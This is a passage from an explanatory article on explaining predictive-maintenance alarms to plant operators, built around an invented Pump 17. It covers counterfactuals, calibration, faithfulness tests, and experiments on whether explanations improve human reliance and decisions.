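R is the predicted life, R* is the target (set slightly high to leave some slack), Dη is how much the change differs from one set of readings to the next, and *d* is the distance from the training data. The subscript + means that negative amounts count as zero, and the λ terms are weights. The sum grows when the change misses the target, is large, varies sharply between sets of readings, or produces unusual readings. The program then tries restoring the altered features to their real values one at a time, keeping each restoration if the prediction still meets the target. This shortens the list of changes an operator has to read.

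The method had trouble with real data. On records from a fleet of more than 33,000 Scania trucks, it found a valid answer in 38% of test cases when the target was a 5% longer life, and in 15% when the target was 50%. These answers changed most of the activity counters that the program could alter (84% to 94%). On one set of simulated engines, it succeeded in 92% of cases for a 10% target but in none for a 50% target. For the one truck that the researchers describe in detail, changing three of eight counters raised the predicted life from 77 to 97 cycles, but they identify the counters only by code numbers.

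"Valid" here means that the prediction changed. The study did not test whether driving a truck differently would make the part last longer. Similarly, blowing cold air on Pump 17's temperature sensor could clear the alarm without improving the bearing's condition.

### Has this happened before?

To find similar past cases, software compares Pump 17's features with those of earlier pump-weeks. A common measure of distance is:

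d(x, x′) = √( Σₖ wₖ(xₖ − x′ₖ)² )

The weights *w* determine how much each feature counts. The software returns the nearest cases along with what inspectors found, such as "three of the five most similar weeks ended with a damaged bearing". Operators can look up the work orders to see what the repair involved.

When a system makes its forecast by matching past cases, like the one Heinrich and colleagues tested on engine data, the matched cases are the basis of the forecast. Similar cases that software adds to a neural network's alarm afterwards are a less reliable explanation. They resemble Pump 17, but the network may have based its score on something else.

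This method also depends on the archive. Faults are rare, and a work order with no failure code can't show what was wrong. Even a large archive may not contain a match. *VIGIL* (Ahuja, Kordjazi and colleagues, 2026) compared 153 sessions of an IT support assistant with more than 60,000 cases that human engineers had resolved, and confirmed similar cases for only 60 sessions, or 39%.

### How sure is the system?

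Pump 17's score of 50% looks like a probability, but it is one only if the model is calibrated. Calibration means that among all pumps with a score of *s*, a share *s* really has a fault:

P(fault | score = s) = s

The invented plant's scores fail this test. Every alarm has a score above 30%, so if the scores were calibrated, more than 30% of the alarms would be real, but only 27% are. With 67 alarms, a gap that small could be due to chance. But if the average alarm scored 50%, as Pump 17 did, inspectors should have found about 33 faults, but they found only 18.

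To correct the scores, an analyst fits a curve to past scores and inspection results. The curve converts each score into the observed share of faults. If 27% of the pumps that scored around 50% had a damaged bearing, the screen should show 27% for Pump 17. This correction needs a reasonable number of faults at each level of the score, which few plants have. It can also go out of date when the machines, the products or the way people use them change.

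A system can also indicate that it has too little data to give an answer. O'Donncha, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-Driven Reasoning for Industrial Maintenance Using Heterogeneous Data*, describe a maintenance assistant from IBM that sorts machines into "Normal", "Needs Attention" and "Not Enough Data". When they evaluated it on about 1,500 machines at 14 sites, it placed a substantial portion in the last category. That label is less satisfying than a percentage, but it warns the operator not to treat a lack of records as a sign of health.

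### What does the system never see?

Calculations on Pump 17's readings cannot reveal what the readings leave out, so operators also need written documentation. Developers often provide this as a "model card", a short description of a model's data, tests and limits. The people who built the system have to list the sensors, the machines, period and machine faults covered by the training data, and the conditions in which the model is untested. For Pump 17, a useful card might state that the system has no record of which product is in the pump and that its training data contained no examples of cracked shafts.

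In the IBM deployment, practitioners overrode the assistant mainly because of local knowledge or upcoming changes in operations. Operators could learn from a card in advance that the system lacks such information. O'Donncha and colleagues also found that the links between sensor data and the machines in the maintenance records were often partial or ambiguous. An operator would want to know this before acting on a reading, because the reading may belong to another machine.

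Documentation can easily go out of date, and a general list of limits doesn't show which ones matter for today's alarm. Software can compare Pump 17's current readings with the range in the training data and display a warning when they fall outside it.

### Models that operators can read directly

A plant can avoid some of these problems by choosing a model that needs no separate explanation. Logistic regression computes the log-odds as *b* + *w*₁*x*₁ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ, so a table like Pump 17's would show the model's actual calculation. A short decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions that a technician can follow on paper. Correlated sensors still make the individual weights in a regression ambiguous, and a weight doesn't establish cause.

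A model that is readable in principle can also be too long to read in practice. Cummins and colleagues describe a fault-prediction system that achieved a low error with 100 rules of six conditions each, or 600 conditions in total, which is more than anyone will check during a night shift.

The loss of accuracy from using a readable model varies. In Heinrich and colleagues' comparison, the system with readable rules was much less accurate than the neural network. But Cummins and colleagues describe a rule-based classifier for bearings that performed nearly as well as the best opaque models, and a neural network that became more accurate when its first layer used signal shapes with a physical meaning. A plant should therefore test a readable model on its own data before assuming it needs an opaque one.

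### Does the explanation match the model?

Engineers often judge an explanation by whether it makes sense to them. Cummins and colleagues describe a gas compressor project in which researchers compared the features SHAP picked out with the accompanying fault reports. This is a useful check, but an explanation can point to a plausible part even when the model relied on something else. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model computed. Researchers usually test it by changing the input and rerunning the model.

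In *Do RUL explanations hold up?*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested three methods of explaining forecasts, using NASA's simulated aircraft engines. They trained small neural networks to forecast how many flights an engine had left, then used each method to rank the readings in each 30-flight window by importance. They set the top 20% of readings to zero, which stood for an average reading. Replacing important readings should change the forecast a lot. It changed by about 36 flights with integrated gradients, 35 with occlusion and only 13 with attention weights, which indicate how strongly a network draws on each moment in the window. In the reverse test, they started with a blank window and restored only the top-ranked readings. Attention weights again did worst by a wide margin, and occlusion did slightly better than integrated gradients.

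Cummins and colleagues list attention among the methods that make a model directly readable, so a buyer could easily mistake an attention chart for a reliable explanation. In Nguyen and colleagues' version, attention gave one weight to each moment, so it couldn't distinguish between sensors. The comparison is limited because the attention weights came from a different type of network than the other two rankings, the test covered only 40 engines, and blanking out cells can create combinations of readings that no engine would produce.

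Nguyen and colleagues also added a little noise to the readings, which barely changed the rankings from any method (the correlation between before and after was about 0.98). This was also true of attention, so stable rankings don't prove that an explanation is faithful to the model. When they retrained the same network from a different random start, the rankings agreed much less, with correlations of 0.63 for integrated gradients and 0.56 for occlusion. If a plant retrains its model overnight, an operator could see different reasons for the same readings the next morning. The researchers recommend giving engineers the results of the deletion and retraining tests along with the model's error.

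A method that passes on one kind of data may fail on another. *NVExplain* (2026) reports a similar replacement test on general forecasting data. Attention passed for 54% of the forecast steps on weather data but for only 13% on exchange rates, where randomly chosen points passed for 17%. Integrated gradients passed for 84% on exchange rates and 49% on weather.

A system can also test each explanation as it produces it. *TSXplain* (Munir, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2019) describes a program that writes a sentence about the readings behind an alarm, such as a spike in temperature. The program then smooths out the spike and runs the network again. If the alarm disappears, it marks its explanation as high-confidence, and otherwise as low-confidence. A hurried operator could easily mistake this rating of the explanation for the chance of a fault. Seven experts and six novices reviewed 20 explanations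 of artificial sensor data. Most considered them relevant and correct, but about a fifth found them insufficient.

### Assistants that answer follow-up questions

An operator looking at a chart of how much each feature contributed to an alarm may want to ask whether the alarm would have cleared if the pump had been cooler. Operators can ask assistants built on large language models such questions in ordinary words. Which questions the assistants can answer reliably depends on what the software retrieves or computes before the model starts writing.

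In IBM's assistant, conventional programs summarise the sensor histories as trends, sudden changes and anomalies, extract recurring problems from old work orders and match these to the failures in an FMEA. The language model uses this evidence to write an assessment with recommendations. A separate set of rules assigns the machine to a condition category, and the software compares the two results. To answer what would have happened if Pump 17 had been cooler, an assistant would also have to rerun the fault model with a normal temperature, which gives 25%. If it skipped that step, it could still write a confident answer, but no calculation would support it.

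When a separate language model explains a fault model's output, the explanation may not describe the fault model's computation. The language model has learned from text what explanations of bearing alarms usually look like, so it can write a good one without any information about how the score was computed. It may also disagree with the diagnosis it is supposed to explain. Kim gave seven language models data from a simulated chemical plant, first without and then with a specialist model's diagnosis. Their average accuracy was 65% without the diagnosis and 77% with it, while the specialist alone reached 83%. In 295 cases the specialist was right and the language model's first answer was wrong. In 140 of these the final answer was still wrong, so an explanation of it would have supported a diagnosis that the specialist had not made.

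Kim chose a specialist that made enough mistakes to study, so the gap could differ at a real plant. But the same question came up with bearing data, where the combination reliably beat the better of its two parts in only one of 22 comparisons.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes judging written explanations by whether they help an observer predict what the model will do with a slightly different input. By this standard, language models' explanations of their own answers are useful. *TimeLitmus* (2026) takes pairs of inputs that differ in a known factor and checks whether the explanations cite that factor. An assistant that explains another model's alarm could take the same tests, but it would be unlikely to pass unless the software gave it that model's attributions or let it run the model.

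Linking each claim to a reading makes the answer easier to question. If the assistant writes that vibration has risen since Tuesday, the operator can open the plot and check. In O'Donncha and colleagues' tests, fewer than 1% of the assistant's statements lacked support in the evidence packet, though another language model, not an engineer, judged this. A link to a reading can confirm that vibration rose, but confirming that the rise triggered the alarm would require a link to an attribution or to a new run of the model.

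The type of evidence also matters. When Kim gave the language models the bearing's expected defect frequencies and the faults they indicate, most became less likely to abandon a correct diagnosis after bad advice. In *PaperTrail* (2026), a study of questions about academic papers, participants trusted the language model less when the interface linked its claims to evidence, but their reliance on it did not change significantly.

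### What users have reported

The most favourable user reports concern VIGIL, an assistant at Amazon that diagnoses problems on employees' computers. It runs diagnostic checks on things like disk space and network status, retrieves support articles and previously resolved cases, and proposes a repair. It carries out low-risk steps by itself, explains the purpose of moderate-risk steps and asks for consent, and blocks high-risk ones. Ahuja and colleagues tested it for ten weeks on 100 computers of a single type.

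Only 23 of the 100 participants completed the final survey. They gave VIGIL 86.2 out of 100 for usability, against an industry average of 68, and 4.29 out of 5 for trust. Eight wrote comments, and one theme was that seeing the assistant's actions and reasoning was critical for trust. These are self-reports, and satisfied users may have been more willing to answer. There was also no version of VIGIL without explanations, so it is unclear how much of the trust came from transparency.

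The pilot's other results should be read with similar care. The 82% figure for problems that users could solve themselves is an automated estimate, not a count of repaired computers. A language model also graded the quality of the answers. Accuracy about the root cause, which matters most to an operator deciding whether to open up a pump, received the lowest grade, 7.1 out of 10.

Studies with people who work on industrial equipment are much smaller or less controlled. In *Intelligent Manufacturing Support* (2025), three employees of Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States rated an assistant's answers to six prompts about using equipment, troubleshooting and safety. The study was informal and didn't compare the assistant with another system. IBM's deployment is far larger, but its case studies don't compare operators with and without the assistant. O'Donncha and colleagues report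 that IBM's assistant produces an assessment in 15 to 30 seconds, while practitioners estimated that gathering and reviewing the same information by hand takes 20 to 30 minutes. The assistant's time doesn't include the time a person needs to check the result.

In *Can LLM Agents Efficiently Identify Appliance Faults?*, McCabe, Lukens and Huang (2026) had language models diagnose a simulated appliance. The models struggled to identify faults consistently from sensor information alone, but the best ones eventually succeeded by narrowing down the possibilities step by step. On a real pump, an assistant would need to ask the operator to inspect the pump for some of those steps.

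## What explanations do to operators' decisions

An explanation can match the model's computation exactly without improving the operator's decision. Studies of whether explanations help often contradict one another, partly because they measure different things. There is no consensus on which explanations help users, if any do, according to the University of Toronto's *Human-AI Interaction* project page.

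### Trust, acceptance, reliance and performance

Stated trust is how much people say they trust a system, usually in a questionnaire. Acceptance is the share of its recommendations that they follow. Appropriate reliance means following the system when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. Overreliance is following wrong advice, and underreliance is overruling right advice. Task performance is how well the job gets done, for example how many faults a crew finds, how quickly and at what cost.

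Acceptance can rise while performance falls. Take the invented plant's 67 alarms, and call an alarm right if an inspection would find a fault. Suppose the plant adds written explanations that sound convincing whether or not the bearing is damaged, and operators start following more alarms of both kinds:

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right alarms followed | 16 | 17 |
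| Right alarms overruled | 2 | 1 |
| Wrong alarms followed | 14 | 29 |
| Wrong alarms overruled | 35 | 20 |
| Acceptance | 30 of 67 (45%) | 46 of 67 (69%) |
| Correct decisions | 51 of 67 (76%) | 37 of 67 (55%) |

Suppose operators come to rely more on the system and order 16 extra inspections, which catch one extra fault. If each inspection halts a production line at a cost of €5,000 and each fault caught saves €10,000, the plant goes from gaining €10,000 to losing €60,000. The operators may still report that they trust the system more than before. If each inspection costs €500, the same change leaves the plant €2,000 better off. The harm from overreliance therefore depends on what it costs to act on bad advice.

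A simple way to measure reliance is to subtract the share of wrong advice people follow from the share of right advice they follow. Someone who follows advice at random has a gap of zero. In the example, the gap shrinks from 60 percentage points to 35. An explanation has to help people tell good advice from bad to widen the gap, because one that only makes them more willing to agree raises both shares.

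### Experiments on maintenance tasks

Few experiments have asked people to make a maintenance decision and varied the explanation they received. Three of them share a co-author, Greg Jamieson of the University of Toronto, and each had 24 participants.

Gentile, Donmez and Jamieson (2023) tested normative and contrastive explanations with a machine learning aid for maintaining a hydraulic system. A normative explanation generally describes what is typical of the condition the model has diagnosed, so that people can compare the current readings with it. According to Gentile's summary in *Publications*, participants given normative explanations decided faster and reported a lower workload. Adding contrastive explanations also made participants better at telling the model's correct estimates from its incorrect ones. This is evidence of more appropriate reliance, in a task similar to an operator's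 with Pump 17.

A 2025 follow-up used the same diagnosis task and added counterfactual explanations to the other two kinds. Participants raised fewer false alarms and showed signs of faster decisions and lower workload. Gentile describes the improvements as minor and advises caution. The summaries give no effect sizes, and 24 people is a small sample, so the results are better evidence that contrastive explanations can help than of how much they help.

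Research on other tasks gives contrastive explanations some further support. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) reports an experiment with 628 people. Some received a one-sided justification of the AI's choice, and others an explanation of how it differed from the choice a person would probably make. The second group became better at making decisions on their own, without losing accuracy. That would matter to a technician who sometimes has to work without the system. However, Winikoff's *Contrastive Explanations of BDI Agents*, a study of software agents that act on beliefs, desires and intentions, found only some evidence that contrastive explanations raise stated trust, and no clear benefit from giving an explanation rather than none.

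*An Empirical Study on Automation Transparency* (Rajabiyazdi, Jamieson and Quispe, 2021), the third Toronto experiment, found no significant effects. Chemical engineering students judged whether a valve, pump or cooler was working normally, malfunctioning slightly or failing. Each student completed 48 trials, 12 with each of four displays. One display gave only the aid's estimate. The others added a chart of the weight the aid gave each of five sensor features, a set of if-then rules, or both.

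The aid was wrong in eight of the 48 trials. In four, it used a feature not on the company's approved list. In the other four, it gave the wrong weight to a reading that company practice treated as unreliable. Students could in principle spot both kinds of mistake from the chart. But the displays made no significant difference to their accuracy, trust, workload or speed, or to how often they followed correct advice or rejected wrong advice.

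This result is weaker evidence against explanations than it may seem, because each student saw only two wrong estimates per display. The odds of rejecting wrong advice were 1.43 times as high with the chart as without it, but the 95% confidence interval implied by the published figures runs from about 0.6 to 3.4, so the chart could have done moderate harm or a great deal of good. The researchers had also taught every student to work out the answer from the five readings, and students who did so had little need for an explanation. The aid's weights came from a formula based on engineering principles rather than from the original model, which was too complicated for the experiment.

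Operators also have to decide what to do once they accept that something is wrong. In *Explainable AI for System Failures* (2020), participants tried to identify which action of an automated system had failed and how to fix the problem. Explanations that named the failed action helped them identify it, but only those that also described the circumstances significantly improved their fixes. Likewise, "probable bearing fault" might be enough to get an operator to stop Pump 17, but a technician choosing a repair would benefit from knowing that the vibration began after an overhaul.

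Driving simulators allow a more realistic test of explanations than a page of readings. A participant drives until the vehicle develops a fault, then tries to identify it using a model's prediction, which is shown alone or with a chart, a text explanation or both. Researchers can measure accuracy, confidence, speed and satisfaction separately to see whether an explanation that people like also helps them find the fault.

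### Inspectors at a Siemens factory

The strongest industrial evidence in favour of explanations comes from quality inspection, not maintenance. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) reports a preregistered experiment at a Siemens factory in Zug, Switzerland. The researchers recruited an entire shift of 56 workers, then excluded six who ran out of time and two who approved every product, leaving 48. The workers averaged nearly 14 years of experience.

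Each worker had 35 minutes to approve or reject 200 photographs of circuit boards, 28 of which showed a defect such as a missing component. All the workers saw a photograph of a sound board for comparison and a quality score from 0 to 100, where anything below 90 suggested a defect. Some workers, chosen at random, also saw a heatmap that coloured the areas where the software suspected a defect. The scores were identical in both groups, and nobody in either group knew how accurate the software was.

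Across 9,600 assessments, workers who saw only the score had an average balanced accuracy of 88.6%, compared with 96.3% for workers who also saw heatmaps. (Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of sound boards approved and the share of defective boards rejected.) The heatmap group found 93% of the defects and the score-only group found 82%. Heatmaps didn't slow the work down, as both groups took about five seconds per image.

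Workers with heatmaps followed 98.6% of the correct predictions, compared with 93.5% in the other group, and overruled 96.9% of the wrong ones, compared with 86.4%. But the software's reported accuracy implies that it was wrong on only five of the 200 images, so both figures for wrong predictions are based on the same five images. Most of the additional correct decisions came from workers overruling correct predictions less often.

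The software alone had a balanced accuracy of 95.6%. A factory that always followed it would therefore have done better than the workers who saw only its score, and nearly as well as those with heatmaps. About three quarters of the workers with heatmaps beat the software, which suggests that people could improve on its judgments once they saw what those judgments were based on.

Senoner and colleagues expected heatmaps to help because experts can compare them with what they know about the product. However, when they repeated the task with non-experts recruited online, heatmaps raised balanced accuracy by 6.3 points, close to the 7.7 points for factory workers. Expertise therefore can't explain most of the benefit. More likely, heatmaps help because anyone can compare the coloured spot with the photograph of a defect-free board and see whether a component is missing.

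This suggests that explanations in general may improve decisions when they make it easy to check whether the advice is right. When checking remains difficult, an explanation can still affect how much people believe the advice, but it does less to help them tell good advice from bad. A similar idea is central to Fok and Weld's 2024 paper on why explanations rarely allow people and AI together to outperform either alone.

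### Heatmaps on chest X-rays

In Senoner and colleagues' second experiment, 113 radiologists in the United States looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays, seven of which contained one. Again, everyone saw a score and one group also saw heatmaps. Balanced accuracy was 79.1% without heatmaps and 83.8% with them. Both groups found 90.4% of the X-rays with lesions, so the improvement came entirely from fewer false alarms on X-rays without lesions.

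Radiologists with heatmaps followed 82.1% of the software's correct predictions, up from 72.4%, but overruled only 50.8% of the wrong ones, down from 57.7%. The paper reports no significance test for that drop, and the software was again wrong on only about five images, so the drop could be due to chance. Even so, the heatmaps didn't improve the detection of mistakes as they had at the factory.

The radiologists performed better anyway because the software was right nine times out of ten. Each radiologist gained about four correct decisions on average by following more of the 45 correct predictions, and lost less than half a decision by following more of the five wrong ones. At the invented plant, 49 of the 67 alarms are wrong. If explanations had the same effect there, operators would gain about two correct decisions on the 18 right alarms and lose about three on the 49 wrong ones. Operators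 might well respond differently to such an unreliable system, but explanations that improve performance in one workplace won't necessarily do so in another where the system's precision is lower.

The hypothesis about easy checking may explain why the two experiments had different results. A worker can look at the coloured patch on a circuit board and see whether a part is missing, whereas a radiologist who looks at the patch on an X-ray still has to diagnose the shadow there. But the experiments also differed in the people, the images and the accuracy of the software, so the difference in results may have other causes.

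### When people can see the rule

Understanding how a system works doesn't necessarily make its advice easy to check. DeStefano, Kellogg, Menietti and Vendraminelli studied Tapestry, the fashion company that owns Coach and Kate Spade, where employees called allocators decide how many of each product to send to each store. Brown describes the study for MIT Sloan in *Why employees are more likely to second-guess interpretable algorithms*.

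For half of the decisions, allocators received advice from a simple rule, a weighted average of the previous three weeks' sales. For the other half, the advice came from a machine learning model that used 16 weeks of sales along with promotions and holidays. They accepted the opaque model's advice more often. When the simple rule produced a surprising number, the allocators thought they knew why, invented an explanation of what it had missed, and overruled it. Where the two models performed about equally well, overruling the simple rule led to more empty shelves and lower sales.

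The study took place in a real workplace with real costs, but it didn't isolate the effect of interpretability. The opaque model also used more data, and allocators knew that their colleagues had helped develop and test it. The researchers attribute the higher acceptance to peer involvement combined with a model that was hard to question. A maintenance firm could reproduce the peer involvement without hiding anything, by having technicians help test the system.

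The result nevertheless fits the hypothesis. An allocator could easily redo the arithmetic of a three-week average, but couldn't know whether the number was right until the sales came in. Similarly, an experienced technician could understand every step of a maintenance rule such as "vibration above this limit and temperature above that one", invent a reason why Pump 17 was an exception, and only find out weeks later whether it was.

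In code review, where programmers decide whether to accept a change to a program, trust and acceptance can diverge widely. Gao, Muñoz Barón and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review*, had 34 people review nine real changes with a language model's advice. The advice came without reasons, with a list of reasons, or with those reasons plus detailed notes on particular lines of code.

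| | Stated trust (out of 5) | Agreement with the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Advice alone | 3.41 | 67% |
| Reasons | 3.77 | 89% |
| Reasons and detailed notes | 3.99 | 77% |

Participants reported the most trust with the detailed notes, but agreed most often when they saw only the list of reasons. Compared with the bare advice, the detailed notes led to more trust and the list of reasons led to more agreement. No other differences were statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, so the apparent drop in agreement from 89% to 77% may be noise. Gao and colleagues also found a flaw in the procedure for assigning the changes to the three conditions, so some of the differences may reflect which changes people saw.

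The researchers suggest that detailed notes give people more to object to, and every comment that disagreed with the AI's reasoning or expressed doubt about it came from people who saw detailed notes. One participant noticed that the argument seemed to contradict the recommendation, and accepted a change that the AI had advised rejecting. By the study's standard this was a mistake, though it looks like healthy scrutiny, because the AI's advice always matched the project's actual decision. Since the study included no wrong advice, it can't show whether detailed notes would have helped people catch any.

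### Explanations from language models

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, asked high school graduates to judge a language model's answers to difficult mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants knew enough to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problem. Each judged four right answers and four wrong ones, and received a small bonus for every correct judgment.

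The study had five groups of 25 participants. One group saw only the model's answers. The other four also saw, respectively, the model's full reasoning trace (the text it generates before answering), a summary of that trace, an argument that the answer was right, and arguments both for and against the answer. The researchers conclude that one-sided arguments and reasoning traces persuade people, but that only the two-sided arguments help them tell right answers from wrong ones.

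Their figures only partly support this. They define false trust as the share of accepted answers that were wrong, and state that explanations increased it. But in their results, false trust was highest with no explanation (47%), lowest with the two-sided one (41%), and in between with the others. People who saw a reasoning trace accepted many more right answers than people who saw none, and about the same number of wrong ones. Each group judged only about 100 answers of each kind, so differences of a few percentage points are weak evidence.

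The responses about helpfulness are more worrying. When people said a reasoning trace helped them understand how the model reached its answer, they accepted the answer 87% of the time and judged it correctly 56% of the time. When they said it hadn't helped, they accepted the answer 36% of the time and judged it correctly 67% of the time. Part of this gap may come from the answers themselves, since a muddled trace may be a sign of a wrong answer. Even so, a firm that chose explanations by asking operators which ones they found helpful could end up with the most misleading ones.

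### Does cheap checking explain the results?

Three of these experiments report how often people followed both right and wrong advice, so it is possible to compare the gaps. Each cell gives the figure without an explanation, then with one:

| Experiment and explanation | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit boards, heatmap | 94% → 99% | 14% → 3% | 80 → 96 |
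| Chest X-rays, heatmap | 72% → 82% | 42% → 49% | 30 → 33 |
| Exam answers, argument for | 60% → 74% | 54% → 58% | 6 → 16 |
| Exam answers, reasoning trace | 60% → 75% | 54% → 54% | 6 → 21 |
| Exam answers, arguments for and against | 60% → 68% | 54% → 47% | 6 → 21 |

The circuit-board results fit the hypothesis best. Workers could check the advice at a glance, and they became better at both following correct advice and overruling wrong advice. The X-ray results also fit, since the heatmaps made radiologists more willing to agree with the software but barely better at judging when they should.

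The exam answers fit less well. Palod and colleagues chose problems that participants would struggle to check, yet the gap widened with every kind of explanation. People may have been able to check single steps of an argument even though they couldn't have solved the whole problem. If so, explanations should have helped people with partial knowledge most. The argument in favour of the answer followed this pattern, raising accuracy from 47% to 61% among people who thought they might solve the problem given time, but only from 47% to 51% among those who said they couldn't. The summary of the reasoning instead helped most when people had no idea how to solve the problem. These subgroups are small, and the participants sorted themselves into them.

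Palod and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Sunnie Kim and others, which found that a language model's explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while giving sources made them rely less on wrong ones. The hypothesis predicts this, because readers can open and check a source. But the links to evidence in *PaperTrail*, which are of little use to readers who don't follow them, did not significantly change people's reliance.

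The maintenance experiments don't settle whether the hypothesis is correct. Contrastive explanations helped participants spot incorrect estimates, which fits the hypothesis, since an explanation such as "a bearing fault rather than misalignment" shows an operator which readings to compare. In the experiment by Rajabiyazdi and colleagues, the chart of weights made some of the aid's mistakes visible at once, so it should have helped if the hypothesis is right, but students showed no clear improvement. This is only slight evidence against the hypothesis because each display had just two wrong estimates. A proper test would vary the explanation and the effort of checking independently, with enough wrong advice to measure both kinds of error, which none of these experiments did.

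For Pump 17, looking at the highlighted reading on a screen only confirms that the reading was high, so the operator needs independent evidence about the bearing. Suppose a reading with a handheld vibration meter costs €50, confirms 17 of the 18 real faults and clears 40 of the 49 sound bearings. If the crew takes a reading after every alarm and halts the line only when the meter indicates a problem, it will carry out 26 inspections instead of 67. If each inspection costs €5,000 and each fault caught saves €10,000, the plant gains about €37,000, compared with a loss of €155,000 if it inspects after every alarm.

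If every alarm called for measuring the bearing, the plant would need only a standing instruction, not explanations. Explanations become useful when different alarms call for different checks, such as measuring the bearing, clearing the inlet or testing a temperature sensor. But if the inlet is blocked and a wrong explanation names the bearing, the crew will measure the bearing, get a normal reading and conclude that the pump is fine.

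## What operators report back, and what the reports leave out

The crew inspects Pump 17's bearing and finds no damage. The operator on shift knows that the pump was handling a hot product that week, which would explain the high temperature reading. The model has no data on products, so nobody can correct it for this unless the operator reports it, and a "not useful" button has no field for the explanation.

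### From a click to a general rule

Feedback can take at least six forms, listed here from least to most informative:

| Form | Example | Cost to the operator | What the system can learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Useful or not useful | "Not useful" | One click | Whether this operator wanted this alarm |
| Verdict after inspection | "Inspected, no damage" | The inspection and a click | Whether the alarm was right |
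| Fault found | "Pitted outer ring" (on another pump) | A closer inspection and a choice of code | Which readings accompany which fault |
| Reason for the mistake | "The product was hot" | A sentence, if the operator knows the reason | Something the sensors don't measure |
| Correction to the explanation | "Temperature should count for less here" | Time to read and understand the explanation | Which input misled the model |
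| General rule | "Ignore high temperature when the product is hot" | Working out when the rule holds | How to treat future alarms on every pump |

"Useful" and "right" are different judgments. An alarm about a fault the crew already knows about is right but not useful, while a false alarm can be useful if someone who goes to check the pump notices a loose bolt.

More informative forms of feedback can also do more damage, because a mistaken rule affects every pump it covers, while a mistaken click affects only one case. For example, the rule about hot products would hide a bearing that really was overheating if the pump was handling a hot product at the time.

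Rules also take more than one person's time. *Human-in-the-Loop Large-Scale Predictive Maintenance of Workstations* (Nikitin and Kaski, 2022) describes a system that predicts problems on thousands of companies' computers. The maintenance engineers could already explain their own checks, such as comparing free disk space with a limit, so the system prompts them for a rule when they find a wrong prediction. The engineers gave their rules in ordinary language, and somebody had to translate each one into code by hand. A rule can return 0.5 when there is too little information to judge the computer, an option that a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button doesn't offer. On past data, adding 20 rules raised the share of problems the model caught from 69% to 77%, with slightly lower precision.

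Collecting even simple verdicts on the predictions took about four hours a week, including contacting customers. Nikitin and Kaski limited the check to eight or nine days (the paper gives both figures) because a longer one could have overloaded the engineers. Most of the predictions they checked led an engineer to open a ticket, but only some matched a problem that a customer had noticed. So whether a prediction counts as right can depend on whether an engineer or a customer judges it.

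### How Senseye collects feedback

Senseye, a Siemens product that monitors factory machines, relies heavily on the forms of feedback that take less effort to give. In *How AI is optimizing factory maintenance transcript*, Acain interviews James Loach, Senseye's head of research. Loach explains that the software has no engineering knowledge of individual machines, because adding it for tens of thousands of them would cost too much, so it has to learn what matters from its users. One layer of the software looks for spikes, trends and other patterns in the sensor data. A second layer works something like the recommender systems that suggest films based on what people liked before. It tries to learn which machine behaviour leads to alerts that get good feedback.

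Loach argues that the software has little to learn from besides operators' feedback, because machines in a well-run factory seldom fail and the same failure can look different in the data each time. But a system that learns from approval learns what operators want to see, which may differ from what is wrong with the machines. If operators dislike alarms about a pump that is awkward to reach, for example, the software could learn to raise fewer of them even when the pump has a fault. The interview is a company's description of its own product, and it includes no measurements of whether the feedback made the alarms more accurate.

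In the second part of the interview, from January 2024, Loach tells Acain that users can also supply context directly by removing periods when a machine was off, entering the line speed, or specifying whether the line is making part A or part B. Entering the product would save the operator at the invented plant from explaining the same false alarm after every batch. Loach also describes a plan to move from thumbs up, thumbs down and text boxes to a conversation with a language model. In one prototype, the language model generated an alert that included an explanation: the data had probably stopped because of a national holiday that nobody had entered.

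According to the *Terminology* page of Siemens' Senseye documentation, the software gives each machine an Attention Index between 0 and 1. When the index reaches 0.5, the software opens a case containing the patterns that contributed to the score. A user can acknowledge the case but can't close it without answering feedback questions. Every closed case therefore has an answer, even if the operator never inspected the machine. Unless the questions allow for "not checked", some of the answers will be guesses.

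The repair or inspection goes into a separate record called a work event. Siemens' *Structure* lists its required fields as the time, the machine, a free-text message, whether the work was routine, and one of six activities such as "visual inspection" or "replacement". An optional field gives the failure mode, chosen from 35 codes. These codes mix symptoms, damage and causes, so a technician who finds a worn bearing could reasonably choose "abnormal noise", "vibration", "excessive wear" or "damaged". The work event has no field for the alarm that prompted the work, so somebody may have to match the two records by machine and date.

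### What a record needs to contain

A plant that wants to learn from Pump 17 needs at least the following information in one place:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Alarm | Pump 17, bearing fault, score 50%, threshold 30% |
| Model version | 3.2 |
| Sensor data | The week's features and a link to the vibration recording |
| Explanation shown | Vibration +2.6, temperature +1.1, motor current +0.4, recent overhaul −0.2 |
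| Action | Inspected the bearing, made no repair |
| Finding | No damage found; the pump was handling a hot product |
| Time | Alarm on Monday at 06:10, inspection on Wednesday at 14:30 |
| Confidence | Fairly sure; grease clean, housing not opened |

Software can fill in the first four fields and the time of the alarm, so the operator has only a short form to complete. The software has to save the explanation when the alarm occurs, because a retrained model can produce a different one. Recording the model version keeps engineers from attributing an earlier model's mistake to the current one.

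The action field needs separate entries for "not inspected" and "inspected, no fault found", because a blank could mean either. The time of the inspection also matters, because a bearing that was sound when the system raised the alarm may be damaged by the time the crew inspects it three weeks later, and the record will then show a false alarm as correct.

### Why the records mislead

Even when operators fill in every form, their reports give a distorted picture of the alarms. The most obvious gap is the alarms that operators ignore, since nobody checks whether those pumps had a fault. Operators tend to inspect the pumps they already suspect, so the inspected alarms aren't representative of the rest.

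A successful repair removes some of the evidence that the alarm was right. If the crew replaces a worn bearing before it fails, there is no failure to confirm the alarm. Unless someone examines the old bearing before throwing it away, the record looks the same as if the replacement had been unnecessary.

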